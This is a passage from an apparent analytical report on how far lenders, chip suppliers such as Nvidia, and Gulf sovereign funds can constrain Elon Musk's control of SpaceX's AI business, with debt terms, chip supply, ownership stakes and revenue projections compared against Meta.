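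Holders of the June bonds have even fewer rights. They can't make SpaceX buy the bonds back if control changes, and SpaceX pledged no assets to them. The bonds fall due on five dates between 2031 and 2056. Their interest rates range from 5.35% for the shortest to 6.65% for the longest, and the interest totals about $1.46 billion a year. As long as SpaceX pays the interest and keeps its other promises, the bondholders can only hold their bonds or sell them.

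A change-of-control clause can strengthen a founder's position by discouraging investors from replacing him. If they gathered enough votes to do so, the company might have to repay its lenders at once.

### Tesla's ratings condition

Tesla's lenders set a stricter term. On 29 September 2026, three weeks before Musk confirmed the merger talks, Tesla signed three credit agreements worth $30 billion. They are a $20 billion term loan that Tesla can draw in up to ten parts over 18 months, a five-year revolving facility of $8 billion, and a 364-day one of $2 billion. CNA's *Tesla lines up $30 billion credit lines as capex, AI push accelerate* (2026) reports that Tesla told investors it had no plans to draw on them in 2026.

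The agreements let Tesla merge with a company that Musk controls if Tesla holds investment-grade credit ratings from at least two of the three main agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch. A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and investment grade is the safer half of the scale. Tesla must hold these ratings from the announcement of the merger until 90 days later, or longer if an agency is considering a downgrade.

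Cape Fear Advisors found that the agreements never name SpaceX. However, the agreements' list of permitted holders includes three trusts through which Musk holds SpaceX shares. Under the 2023 facility that these agreements replaced, Musk could gain more than half of Tesla's votes without any consequence under its terms, but Tesla would have needed its lenders' consent to merge with SpaceX. The lenders have now given that consent before seeing the deal, in exchange for the ratings condition.

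Tesla has some margin, because a cut by Moody's alone would not break the condition. Moody's rates it Baa3, one downgrade away from losing investment grade, while S&P and Fitch both rate it BBB, two downgrades away. If SpaceX and Tesla announced a merger on 22 December, the test would normally end on 22 March, possibly well before regulators in China and the European Union had finished their work. But rating agencies often review a company's rating when it announces a large merger, and a review would extend the test.

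If Tesla failed it, the merger would count as a change of control and the lenders could declare a default. But with nothing borrowed, they would have no loan to call in. They could end Tesla's right to borrow up to $30 billion, which would inconvenience the merged company but not stop the merger.

The amount lenders can withhold also shrinks with time. Jornal do Comércio's *Tesla fecha acordos de US$ 30 bilhões em linhas de crédito* (2026) reports that the unused part of the term loan falls to $10 billion after a year and $5 billion after 15 months, and expires after 18 months. Without new borrowing or renewals, the lenders could withhold $18 billion in October 2027 and $8 billion from April 2028.

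Tesla must also keep at least $5 billion of liquidity (cash and similar resources). Fakti.bg, citing the news site Electrek, puts Tesla's cash at about $43 billion. Analysts expected Tesla to spend almost $10 billion more than it brought in during 2026. At that rate, it could go nearly four years before breaking this covenant.

The ratings condition could matter more if SpaceX bought Tesla and the condition then failed. SpaceX's revolving facility treats some defaults on other debts of $500 million or more as defaults on the facility, and it counts undrawn commitments toward that amount. A default on Tesla's bank debt might therefore cause a default on SpaceX's facility. Cape Fear Advisors leaves the question of whether it would to lawyers.

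### Bond prices and the cost of the next loan

Investors can sell SpaceX's bonds at any time, so the bonds' prices roughly indicate lenders' confidence. The June sale began well, with orders peaking at $89 billion for $25 billion of bonds, according to NDTV's *SpaceX Sells $25 Billion In Bonds To Cut Elon Musk's Interest Burden*. The 30-year bonds paid 1.75 percentage points more than US government bonds.

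Within days, a large dealer was quoting the bonds at up to 0.28 percentage points more than that (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). A bond's payments are fixed, so buyers who want a higher return pay a lower price for it. If government bond yields stay the same, a rise of 0.28 points lowers the price of a 30-year bond at this interest rate by about 3.5%. Across all five sets of bonds, investors had lost about $305 million on paper, or 1.2% of what they had paid. Traders could not recall another recent deal that had weakened so sharply.

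The sellers are unlikely to have feared that SpaceX would soon run out of money, since it had $100.8 billion in cash and similar securities on 19 June, according to Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026). They may have worried more about what Musk would do over thirty years. A fund manager quoted by Treasury & Risk (2026) called SpaceX a "trust me" story. Fortune (2026) reported that by July investors had also become less eager to lend for AI in general, after Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Oracle had sold more than $300 billion of bonds since the start of 2025.

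SpaceX had to offer more in November. The trust that finances its Nvidia chips sold about $32 billion of notes, and the largest part pays 8.259% a year. The average yield on US investment-grade bonds was 5.95% that day, according to UDN's *SpaceX發債320億美元買輝達晶片 銀行先設防*. Moody's rated most of the notes A3, one grade above SpaceX, so the rating doesn't explain the high rate. Davis Hebert of CreditSights said that investors had lost money on SpaceX's earlier unsecured bonds and wanted a higher yield before they would buy again. This kind of deal was also unfamiliar.

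The notes soon traded slightly above face value, at times at 101%, according to *SpaceX Anleihe* (2026), so SpaceX may have offered a higher interest rate than it needed to. At the rates in that article, the trust pays about $730 million a year more at first than it would at the investment-grade average. SpaceX's AI business brought in that much revenue every nine days in the third quarter. A higher interest rate alone is unlikely to slow SpaceX's spending while customers are paying so much for computing.

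Losing its investment-grade rating would hurt SpaceX more than a higher interest rate would. The market for investment-grade bonds is worth about $8 trillion, NDTV reports, while the markets for riskier bonds and loans total $3 trillion. Robert Schiffman, a credit analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought that a company with $80 billion to $100 billion of debt could not finance itself in the riskier market. Rating agencies have said that SpaceX could cut its investments to protect its rating, according to Treasury & Risk. If it did, lenders would influence the size of Musk's clusters even without a covenant, because he needs to borrow again.

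SpaceX can partly avoid this pressure by keeping the chip debt in a separate trust, which helps protect its own credit rating. The trust's lenders still depend on SpaceX, which must pay rent on the chips even if they fail or a natural disaster destroys them.

### Which lenders could restrain Musk

The banks behind the revolving facility are in the weakest position. Their main right is to withhold $5 billion, which Musk could replace from SpaceX's cash within a day. They have lent little or nothing, so refusing to lend would put little of their money at risk, but they would risk losing fees on much larger deals.

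Bondholders have more money at stake but fewer ways to act. Their rights matter only if SpaceX misses a payment or breaks another promise. By then the company would probably be short of cash, and bondholders would have to choose between a costly bankruptcy and accepting less than they are owed.

The holders of the chip notes have better protection. If SpaceX stopped paying rent, the trust's managers could take back the chips, for which the trust is paying about $47.3 billion. SpaceX would have trouble replacing that many chips while supply is scarce. The trust is due to repay the principal in less than four years, so the debt should shrink as the chips lose value, and the noteholders' power shrinks along with the debt.

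Lenders have shown little interest in what Musk does with AI. The bridge loan's covenants, as SpaceX describes them, cover debt, collateral, the sale of businesses and changes to SpaceX's line of business, but not what its models may do or who may use them. In November, the Financial Times reported that banks had tried to stop SpaceX from sending into space the chips that secured their loan, because they feared they couldn't recover and sell the chips after a default. This is the closest any lenders came to restricting what Musk does with AI. It is unclear whether the final contract includes the ban, and SpaceX says it will use these chips on the ground.

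The lenders SpaceX asks for its next loan have the most power. They can refuse and lose only the interest they hoped to earn, and if many of them refused together, Musk would struggle to find another $40 billion. He could still use SpaceX's cash, sell shares or build more slowly, so a refusal would take months to have much effect. In November, enough lenders agreed to lend at about 8% interest. They will keep this power as long as SpaceX spends more than it earns.

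## What chip suppliers and sovereign funds can demand

SpaceX can borrow from hundreds of institutions, but its AI clusters run on chips from one company, Nvidia. If Nvidia stopped selling to Musk, he could not replace its chips as quickly as he could replace a bank loan. Sovereign funds from the Persian Gulf have invested billions of dollars in his companies, but he would have had little trouble raising the same money elsewhere.

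### Nvidia and the shortage of chips

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI accelerators, and customers want more of them than it can supply. According to SpaceX's transcript (2026), Musk told investors on 4 August 2026 that SpaceX had decided to "build exclusively on NVIDIA" because he thought Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system was the best AI computer. He plans to put a modified version of the system in the AI satellites that SpaceX hopes to start launching in 2027.

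By Emerson's reasoning, Musk increased Nvidia's power over him when he gave up other suppliers. He may have expected favourable treatment in return. On the same call he described an "understanding" that SpaceX would receive a very significant percentage of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027. Two months earlier, however, SpaceX had told investors that it had no long-term contracts with its chip suppliers and bought all its GPUs through individual purchase orders. It warned that suppliers might favour its competitors, raise prices at short notice, demand large prepayments or delay deliveries. Unless SpaceX has since signed a firmer agreement, Nvidia can do any of this with orders it has not yet accepted.

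Nvidia has a lot of discretion over who gets scarce chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that the company tries to allocate them fairly and avoids sending them to customers whose data centres aren't ready. Musk plans to have far more power and cooling than chips, which should help SpaceX under that approach, though the reason he gave was that GPUs are expensive compared with everything else on the site. Nvidia has also accommodated him. In late 2023, at his request, it took thousands of GPUs it had reserved for Tesla and sent them to X instead.

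### What a refusal would cost Nvidia

Suppose SpaceX orders $20 billion of chips that cost Nvidia $5 billion to make. If other customers are waiting, Nvidia can sell the chips to them instead and lose nothing. If demand has fallen and Nvidia can sell only half the chips elsewhere, it gives up $10 billion in sales and saves at most $2.5 billion in production costs, so it loses at least $7.5 billion. Refusing Musk therefore costs Nvidia least during a shortage, when he would also find it hardest to buy chips from anyone else.

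SpaceX's orders could be much larger than $20 billion. It would need roughly $110 billion of GPUs to grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 10 gigawatts a year later, based on Bernstein's estimate of nearly $14 billion per gigawatt. Losing a customer of that size would hurt Nvidia badly once the shortage ended.

A refusal could also frighten other customers. If Nvidia cut off SpaceX over how Musk used AI, every other large buyer would have to consider whether it might be next. Google and Amazon already design their own AI chips, and others would have more reason to do the same.

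Nvidia's investments give it another, smaller reason to keep supplying Musk. It bought shares in xAI and put money into the fund that leases chips to the company. If Nvidia had put its whole planned contribution of up to $2 billion into xAI's last share sale, it would now hold about 19 million SpaceX shares, with 0.03% of the votes. Those shares would give it almost no say in how SpaceX is run, and their value is small compared with the possible chip sales.

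### Conditions on how customers use chips

Nvidia has previously restricted how customers use its products, but for commercial reasons. In 2017 it changed the software licence for its GeForce gaming cards to forbid their use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. This pushed customers towards its more expensive data-centre chips.

A licence for some of Nvidia's own AI models has included a condition that users lose the right to use a model if they disable its safety guardrails without adding similar ones. A similar clause in a chip sale could cover Grok and any other model that SpaceX trained. But Nvidia would need a way to find out what SpaceX was doing with its chips, and it has little commercial reason to check.

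Nvidia also loses much of its power when it delivers the chips. In 2025 it opposed proposals to build remote off-switches into GPUs and said its chips had none. It could still withhold repairs and software updates, which would gradually make a cluster less reliable. But if Musk used chips he already had to train a model for a harmful purpose, Nvidia probably couldn't stop him in time.

### Foundries, memory makers and export licences

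Nvidia designs its chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones. TSMC sells to Nvidia and not to SpaceX, so it could put pressure on Musk only through a dispute with Nvidia, one of its largest customers. Most of TSMC's advanced factories are in Taiwan, although Manufacturing Dive reports that its second plant in Arizona should reach high-volume production in the second half of 2027. A war or blockade around Taiwan would interrupt the chip supply of every AI company, including Musk's. He therefore depends on Taiwan's security, but that dependence gives nobody a practical way to influence his conduct.

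Memory chips are also scarce. Musk told investors that memory was the main limit on AI computing, with supply growing by about 20% a year and demand by 200% or more. He sells computing, so he may be exaggerating. A real shortage would let memory makers charge more, but they too sell mostly to chip and server companies, and have no obvious interest in what Musk does with his models.

Governments have more power over the supply of chips. In 2020 the United States began requiring factories anywhere in the world to get a licence before using certain American technology, including manufacturing equipment, to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC, whose factories were in Taiwan, stopped supplying Huawei that September.

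The US government couldn't easily use export licences against SpaceX's main clusters, because they govern goods and technology that go abroad or to foreign buyers, and Musk's largest data centres are in the United States. They would matter if he built clusters in other countries. Breaking export law could also harm SpaceX's other businesses, since the company could lose its export privileges or its right to bid for government contracts. Federal agencies provided about a fifth of its revenue in 2025, or roughly $3.7 billion.

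The government also depends on SpaceX, which launches its astronauts and many of its military satellites. When Donald Trump threatened to cancel Musk's contracts in June 2025, Musk said he would retire the spacecraft that carries astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours, and the government kept most of its business with SpaceX. Each side could have seriously damaged the other, which probably made both reluctant to go further.

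### Other suppliers and chips already installed

Musk could turn to AMD, which invested in xAI in 2024 and sells competing accelerators. SpaceX would have to adapt its software and redesign parts of its data centres, and it warns investors that changing suppliers can take a long time and may not succeed. TSMC also makes AMD's most advanced chips, so Musk would still depend on the same foundry after switching.

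Musk could also rent more computing capacity. SpaceX already has multi-year commitments to cloud companies for part of its AI work and must pay for that capacity whether or not it uses it. But these companies also buy scarce chips, and Musk said SpaceX found no spare capacity when it looked.

Musk's best protection against a chip supplier refusing to sell to him is the 1.7 gigawatts of computing that SpaceX had installed by the end of September. He expects to use perhaps 10% of the company's computing to train Grok in future, which would be one gigawatt if SpaceX reached 10 gigawatts, less than it already has. If Nvidia stopped selling to him, he could still train Grok on that scale by taking computing back from SpaceX's tenants as their contracts allowed. He would give up rent, and competitors with newer chips would overtake him within a year or two.

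### Terafab

Musk's long-term alternative is Terafab, a plan by SpaceX and Tesla to make their own chips with help from Intel. *Musk unveils “Terafab” chip venture spanning Tesla, SpaceX, and xAI* (w.media, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the companies expected an initial cost of $20 billion to $25 billion, while Morgan Stanley estimated a total of $35 billion to $45 billion. The plan has since grown. The Information puts it at $55 billion, while Park's *SpaceX and Tesla Are Building Their Own $119 Billion Chip Factory* gives $119 billion for the whole project and $16.8 billion for the first phase, slightly more than SpaceX spent on AI data centres and equipment in the third quarter.

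The main plant will be built on the site of a former coal power station in Grimes County, Texas. Park reports that SpaceX, Tesla and Intel formalised their joint venture in early August, after a tax agreement and a non-refundable $10 million payment. The state government also gave SpaceX a $30 million grant, according to Fortune (2026). The grant is about 0.2% of the cost of the first phase, so threatening to withdraw it would give Texas little influence over Musk.

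Tesla is building a smaller research factory in Austin for about $3 billion. It will process a few thousand wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) each month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon’s Terafab Is Moving at “Light Speed”* (2026). Peddie expects it to produce small batches of Tesla's AI5 chip in late 2026 or early 2027. The Grimes County plant should make its first chips in late 2027, including a radiation-resistant one for SpaceX's satellites, and reach large volumes after that.

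Terafab therefore can't replace Nvidia in time for Musk's 2027 targets, even if everything goes to plan. It may not replace Nvidia later either. According to Manufacturing Dive, only about 20% of its planned output is for use on Earth, and that includes chips for Tesla's cars and robots. SpaceX expects to keep buying a significant portion of its computing hardware from other companies.

The plant would also make Musk dependent on new suppliers. He would need advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on the wafers, from the Dutch company ASML, and other equipment from several specialist firms, according to Kiplinger's *Five Questions About SpaceX’s Computer Chip Ambitions*. He would have to compete for these machines with TSMC, Samsung and Intel itself.

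Intel has less power over Musk than its expertise suggests, because it needs his business at least as much as he needs its help. Intel confirmed that it was working on the project, according to Manufacturing Today's *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab*, and the plant will use Intel's newest manufacturing process. Intel's chief executive had warned that the company might stop making chips for others if it couldn't find an outside customer for that process.

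### How much the Gulf investors own

Gulf investors, including the state funds of Qatar and Oman and Abu Dhabi's MGX, invested in Musk's AI business mainly through xAI's private share sales. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, put $3 billion into the last of these sales, according to Fortune (2026). xAI's merger with SpaceX then converted all these holdings into SpaceX shares.

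SpaceX's prospectus doesn't give the size of these stakes because they fall below the reporting threshold, according to Semafor. The sums that Humain and two other Saudi investors have disclosed allow a rough estimate.

| Investor | What it disclosed | Estimated SpaceX shares | Portion of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain | $3 billion in xAI's last round | 28 million | 0.05% |
| Kingdom Holding | 0.34% of SpaceX before the listing | 42 million | 0.07% |
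| Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, personally | 0.29% of SpaceX before the listing | 36 million | 0.06% |

The table assumes that the investors have kept their shares and each share carries one vote. Kingdom Holding's percentage comes from Zawya, and the prince's comes from Arab News' *Kingdom Holding says SpaceX stake could be worth nearly $6bn after IPO*. Together, these shares were worth about $15 billion on 2 December and carried less than 0.2% of the votes.

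Kingdom Holding is the prince's investment company, not a sovereign fund. But he may not be fully independent of the Saudi government, which detained him for nearly three months in 2017 and 2018 during what it called an anti-corruption campaign.

The funds of Qatar, Oman and Abu Dhabi could own more, but the reporting rule limits how much. An investor with just under 5% of SpaceX's one-vote shares could hold about 400 million shares, worth $57 billion, but only 0.6% of the votes.

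Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Draws Billions in Orders From Middle East Funds* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and Kuwait's fund had also each ordered between $1 billion and $5 billion of shares in the listing, and that Qatar's fund was likely to place a large order. Investors often receive fewer shares than they order. Even if each of the three funds had received $5 billion of shares, their combined voting power would have grown by less than 0.2 percentage points.

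None of the five directors in SpaceX's Class B seats comes from a Gulf fund, and a fund that wanted one of the other seats would need Musk's support. A fund could still have a private right to information, which is common in young companies but often ends when a company lists. US rules also restrict listed companies from giving important information to selected shareholders before the public, unless those shareholders agree to keep it confidential.

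### The data centre in Saudi Arabia

Humain is also connected to Musk through a November 2025 agreement with xAI to develop 500 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Saudi Arabia and deploy Grok there, according to Inc. Arabia. When Humain announced its $3 billion investment the following February, it said the investment built on that partnership. Humain calls itself both a "strategic development partner" and an investor.

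These facts don't show why either side agreed. Humain may have invested to make sure xAI built the data centre, or because it expected to make money from the coming merger with SpaceX. Musk may have wanted cheap energy, a new market for Grok, or another investor. At Epoch AI's price, the 500-megawatt data centre would cost about $22 billion, more than seven times what Humain invested.

The project also needs licences from the US government to export advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 it allowed Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At roughly two kilowatts each, including supporting equipment, these would use about 70 megawatts, a seventh of the planned capacity. The US government can therefore limit what Musk and the Saudi state build together, though it has little power over chip deliveries to his American sites.

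If the data centre opened, Saudi Arabia would gain more power over Musk as its host than as a shareholder. It could cut off the electricity, refuse permits or seize equipment. Brazil put similar pressure on Musk in August 2024, when its Supreme Court froze Starlink's Brazilian assets because of alleged violations by X, which was then a separate company. X at first refused to obey the court, but it later paid its fines, named a legal representative and blocked the accounts the court had specified. Few investors or lenders have changed Musk's conduct as clearly, though the court had also banned X from the country, so the freeze was not the only pressure on him.

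A Saudi threat would affect only part of his business, because 500 megawatts would be 5% of a 10-gigawatt total and he could run the same models elsewhere.

### Are sovereign funds passive shareholders?

Economists disagree about how much sovereign funds influence the companies they invest in. Kotter and Lel (2011), in *Friends or Foes?*, found that the funds behaved much like passive institutional investors and had little long-term effect on companies' performance or governance. Dewenter, Han and Malatesta (2010), in *Firm Values and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments*, found that slightly more than half of the companies in their sample later had at least one event suggesting that the fund was monitoring or influencing them. Some of these events helped the company, such as a business deal in the fund's home country. Humain's data-centre agreement with xAI is similar, although it came before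 the investment.

*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount*, by Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson (2015), compared purchases of listed companies' shares by sovereign funds with similar purchases by private investors. Share prices rose after both, but less when the buyer was a sovereign fund. This gap was larger when the fund took a board seat, or when a fund under strict government control bought a larger stake. Companies' profitability and sales growth also declined in the three years after a sovereign fund invested. The economists concluded that political influence probably reduced the companies' value.

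The known Gulf stakes in SpaceX are tiny, and Musk controls who sits on the board, so the conditions linked to greater influence in that study are mostly missing. A fund can still object publicly, as Norway's sovereign fund did in November 2025 when it voted against Musk's pay package at Tesla. The fund owned a little over 1% of the company, and the package passed easily.

US law gives foreign funds another reason to stay passive. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, can review foreign investments that might threaten national security. If a company works with critical technologies, the committee can examine even a small investment that gives the investor a board seat, access to confidential technical information or a say in important decisions about the technology. The committee can demand changes to the deal, and the president can block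 it. A fund that wants to avoid a review will therefore do without such rights.

These rules protect the United States from foreign interference, but they also help a founder keep control while raising billions of dollars from foreign state investors, because the law discourages those investors from asking for any influence. Neither SpaceX nor xAI responded to questions about a possible review of their merger, according to BetaNews' *SpaceX absorbs xAI in $1.25T merger ahead of record IPO* (2026).

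### The five questions for Nvidia and the Gulf funds

| Question | Nvidia | Gulf funds |
|---|---|---|
| What do they hold? | New chips that they can mostly refuse to sell | Small stakes with few votes, and money for future share sales |
| Can Musk replace it? | Only slowly, and not with Terafab before 2028 | Easily, while other investors want SpaceX shares |
| Can they afford to use it? | Yes in a shortage, but a refusal could drive other customers away | Yes, they can sell their shares or invest in his competitors |
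| Do they care about his conduct? | Mainly about his orders and their own reputation | About returns, and perhaps about data centres and AI for their own countries |
| When does their power lapse? | For each batch of chips, when they deliver it | For each investment, when they pay |

Nvidia could slow Musk's expansion within months because he can't quickly replace its chips, but it has little business reason to do so over how he uses AI. The Gulf governments may care more about what his AI does, at least in their own countries, but their shares give them almost no power over that.

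### Would a state's influence be a desirable check?

A government can care about harms that a lender or chip maker would ignore. If Musk used AI to interfere in an election, a bondholder would still receive interest, but a democratic government might have a reason and a duty to act. Foreign state investors might also do some good by making power less concentrated, as Bostrom hopes worldwide share ownership will.

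The hope that a sovereign investor will restrain an owner is weaker when a few people control the investing state. Saudi Arabia's crown prince chairs Humain. If Humain could overrule Musk, one powerful man would be restraining another, and neither would answer to voters. The two might also cooperate. A ruler who wanted AI for surveillance could offer Musk land, energy and money in exchange for it, and the ruler's influence would then make the AI more dangerous.

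Democratic governments can misuse this kind of influence too. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. The government was using a power that Congress had granted to protect national security to raise money. An official could also ask Musk for favourable treatment on X, or for military use of Grok, in exchange for a licence or contract, and the public might never find out.

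A state that wants to restrain Musk's use of AI would do better to pass a law that applies to every company, with penalties that courts can review. It could enforce that law without owning shares in SpaceX.

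## Whether an owner can outgrow outside money

Investors and lenders can restrain an owner by refusing him money, but only while he needs it. Meta paid for most of its data centres out of advertising profits, so investors and lenders have had little to withhold. SpaceX still spends more than it earns, but its AI revenue is growing so fast that the company might one day fund itself too.

### What Zuckerberg can do with Meta's earnings

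In 2025, the last full year for which Meta has published accounts, its operations brought in $115.8 billion in cash. It spent $72.2 billion on capital projects, mostly data centres and servers, and paid about $31.6 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. If it had paid shareholders nothing, it could have spent 60% more on capital projects without borrowing.

Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has about 61% of the votes, because nearly all of his shares carry ten votes each. Other shareholders therefore have a claim on about 87 cents of every dollar Meta reinvests, but they can't stop him from reinvesting it.

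Reality Labs, Meta's division for virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, lost about $77 billion from 2021 to 2025. Even after Zuckerberg's cuts in late 2022, its annual loss rose from $13.7 billion that year to $16.1 billion in 2023. Like the oil companies Jensen described, Meta could keep funding a project its investors disliked because it didn't need to ask them for more money.

Meta's advertisers have little power over Mark Zuckerberg because there are millions of them. In July 2020, more than a thousand companies stopped advertising on Facebook to protest hate speech on the site. Meta's revenue was still 22% higher that quarter than a year earlier.

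### Why Meta shared the cost of Hyperion

Meta nevertheless took outside money for Hyperion, a data centre in Louisiana planned for at least two gigawatts. In October 2025 it formed a joint venture with Blue Owl, an investment firm, to develop the site for about $27 billion. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Most of the money came from bonds sold to the asset manager PIMCO and other investors. The $27 billion covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not the chips. That is about $13.5 billion per gigawatt, close to Epoch AI's estimate for a site without computers.

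Meta rents the site for four years at a time and can choose whether to renew. If it leaves within the first 16 years and the site has lost too much value, it must cover part of the loss. The bonds pay 6.58% interest, roughly one percentage point more than Meta's own long-term bonds paid that month, which adds about $270 million a year on $27 billion.

Meta had several reasons to accept this cost. The arrangement left it cash for chips, which it expects to replace much sooner than buildings. It also lets Meta leave Hyperion if its needs change and keeps the venture's debt off Meta's balance sheet. Meta's spending was also about to catch up with its earnings. In January 2026, it planned capital expenditure of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, which was as much as or more than all the cash its operations produced in 2025.

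Blue Owl and the bondholders got very little power over Zuckerberg in return. The venture gives them no votes in Meta, and Meta manages the construction and the property. As majority owner, Blue Owl probably has a say in whether the venture sells or refinances the site. If Meta stopped paying rent, the venture could look for another tenant, but it would have no claim on Meta's models.

Zuckerberg therefore has sole control of Meta without being close to owning all of it, and he gained that control before the AI spending began. His case counts against the restraint argument. But Meta spent two decades building a business that could pay for clusters, and a founder who starts with an AI company has to find that money elsewhere.

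### SpaceX's AI business begins to earn

SpaceX's AI business lost money until the middle of 2026. The figures for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 come from jmaietta, a private web page that tabulates the prospectus. The second-quarter figures come from SiliconANGLE, and the third-quarter revenue figure comes from *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026).

| Period | AI revenue | AI operating profit or loss |
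|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.20 billion | −$6.36 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $0.82 billion | −$2.47 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $2.56 billion | −$1.26 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $7.56 billion | About $1 billion (estimate) |

Hargreaves Lansdown reports that the AI business became profitable in the third quarter. The profit shown in the table is an estimate. SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion that quarter, and Starlink and related services made $2.37 billion. The second-quarter figures imply that the rocket business lost about $0.5 billion in that quarter. If it lost the same amount in the third, the AI business made about $1 billion.

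At least $1.6 billion of SpaceX's $4.4 billion net income came from something other than operations, such as investment gains or tax, and may not recur. The AI figures also include X and, since the third quarter, Cursor.

Cash from operations rose quickly too. Peers writes in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* that SpaceX burned $16 billion in cash in the second quarter. It spent $18.4 billion on capital projects, so its operations must have brought in about $2.4 billion. The same subtraction gives $9.6 billion for the third quarter. SpaceX had delayed paying some suppliers, which may have raised that figure.

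### A tenant that is also a rival

Most of the new revenue comes from renting computing capacity to other AI companies, and Anthropic is the largest of them. Under a May 2026 agreement described in the prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026), Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months. Either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so at any time SpaceX could count on only about three months of rent, or $3.75 billion.

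By September, Anthropic could spend up to $84.5 billion with SpaceX through 2029 under an expanded agreement, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay SpaceX Up to $84.5 Billion for Compute*. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* gives a later maximum of $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026 if all the capacity is ready. Anthropic can now leave with 90 days' notice only after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027.

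SpaceX has other large customers for its computing power. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) describes a contract worth about $30 billion in total. It let Google withdraw if SpaceX failed to provide the Nvidia chips by 30 September, with a one-month grace period. The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026) reports a contract with a customer SpaceX didn't name. The German article *SpaceX-Milliarden-Deal befeuert die Fantasie* describes another contract, signed in July with an unnamed customer. An analyst at William Blair believes that customer is the US Defense Department.

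| Customer | Monthly payment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.25 billion at first, about $3.1 billion from December 2026 | To 2029 |
| Google | $0.92 billion | October 2026 to June 2029 |
| Unnamed, signed in July 2026 | About $1.1 billion | Six months |
| Unnamed, signed in September 2026 | $1.11 billion | From December 2026 |

One customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic, according to Business Today. That is about $5.0 billion, or two-thirds of its AI revenue. Without that money, SpaceX would have used about $15 billion more cash than it brought in that quarter, instead of $10 billion.

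Anthropic also competes with xAI, so either company might end the deal for reasons unrelated to price. Anthropic might not want to depend on a rival for chips, or Musk might decide that his chips were helping a competitor too much. CoinGape lists Anthropic's commitments to other suppliers, including at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, and about $161.2 billion in equipment leases connected with Broadcom. Many of these are hard to cancel, so if Anthropic had to cut its spending, it would have a reason to start with SpaceX.

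Some of the rent may also come indirectly from investors. In 2025 Anthropic lost more than $8 billion from operations on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, so it relied on investors to pay some of its bills. If investors lost confidence in AI companies in general, Musk could find it harder to attract lenders and tenants at the same time.

But if Anthropic stopped renting chips from SpaceX, Musk could immediately use them to train Grok, though he would lose future cash. He would gain no such capacity if a lender refused to pay for the next cluster. SpaceX's chief financial officer, Johnsen, said that either side can end nearly all of the contracts after a few months because SpaceX will want the computing capacity for its own products. Anthropic may care more than a bank does about how a rival uses AI, but leaving would be a poor way to stop Musk from misusing Grok.

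### The company's projections

In August, Musk told analysts that SpaceX would reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030, The Next Web reported. In October, he said that annualised revenue could reach $500 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, according to Financial Express. Annualised revenue assumes that one period's sales continue for a full year, so a growing company's annualised figure at the end of a year is higher than its actual revenue for that year.

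Johnsen's target of $100 billion by the end of 2026 is much easier to believe. SpaceX would need revenue of about $8.3 billion in December, up from an average of $4.9 billion a month in the third quarter. Google's rent adds $0.9 billion and the September contract adds $1.1 billion. If Anthropic's payments also rise from about $1.7 billion to $3.1 billion, monthly revenue reaches $8.3 billion. The target then depends on SpaceX opening the promised capacity on time.

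The 2027 target is harder to support. SpaceX's other businesses earn about $28 billion a year, so with 13 gigawatts installed, each gigawatt would have to bring in about $36 billion a year to reach $500 billion and about $75 billion to reach $1 trillion. In the third quarter, AI revenue was about $20 billion a year per gigawatt. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) are unusually optimistic about SpaceX's building plans in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, and had already found 3.6 gigawatts under construction. Their earlier estimate of more than $300 billion in annualised revenue from 10 gigawatts is only a little over $30 billion per gigawatt.

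SpaceX also claims "less than one year payback periods" on its AI investments, in a statement quoted by NDTV Profit's *SpaceX Agrees To $40 Billion Chip-Financing Deal With Apollo*. Its AI revenue rose by $5.0 billion between the second and third quarters, equivalent to $20 billion a year, which is more than the $15.8 billion it spent on AI equipment and sites in the second quarter. This seems to support the claim, but some of the increase came from buying Cursor, and some probably came from renting out capacity that SpaceX had built earlier. SpaceX must also pay its running costs out of that revenue.

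Over the whole AI business, payback looks much slower. The estimated $1 billion profit plus second-quarter depreciation of $1.9 billion comes to $2.9 billion a quarter, or $11.6 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors puts total AI capital expenditure up to the end of September at $58.8 billion, about five times that annual figure. This comparison is somewhat unfair to SpaceX because it includes sites that hadn't opened and the cost of developing Grok. New contracts at higher rents may well pay back within a year, but the accounts don't yet show it.

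### Paying for two, five or eight gigawatts

The table shows how much cash an owner would need each year, after running costs, to build new capacity at about $40 billion per gigawatt, roughly what SpaceX's accounts imply. It compares those sums with SpaceX's annualized cash from operations of $38.4 billion (four times its third-quarter figure) and Meta's $115.8 billion in 2025.

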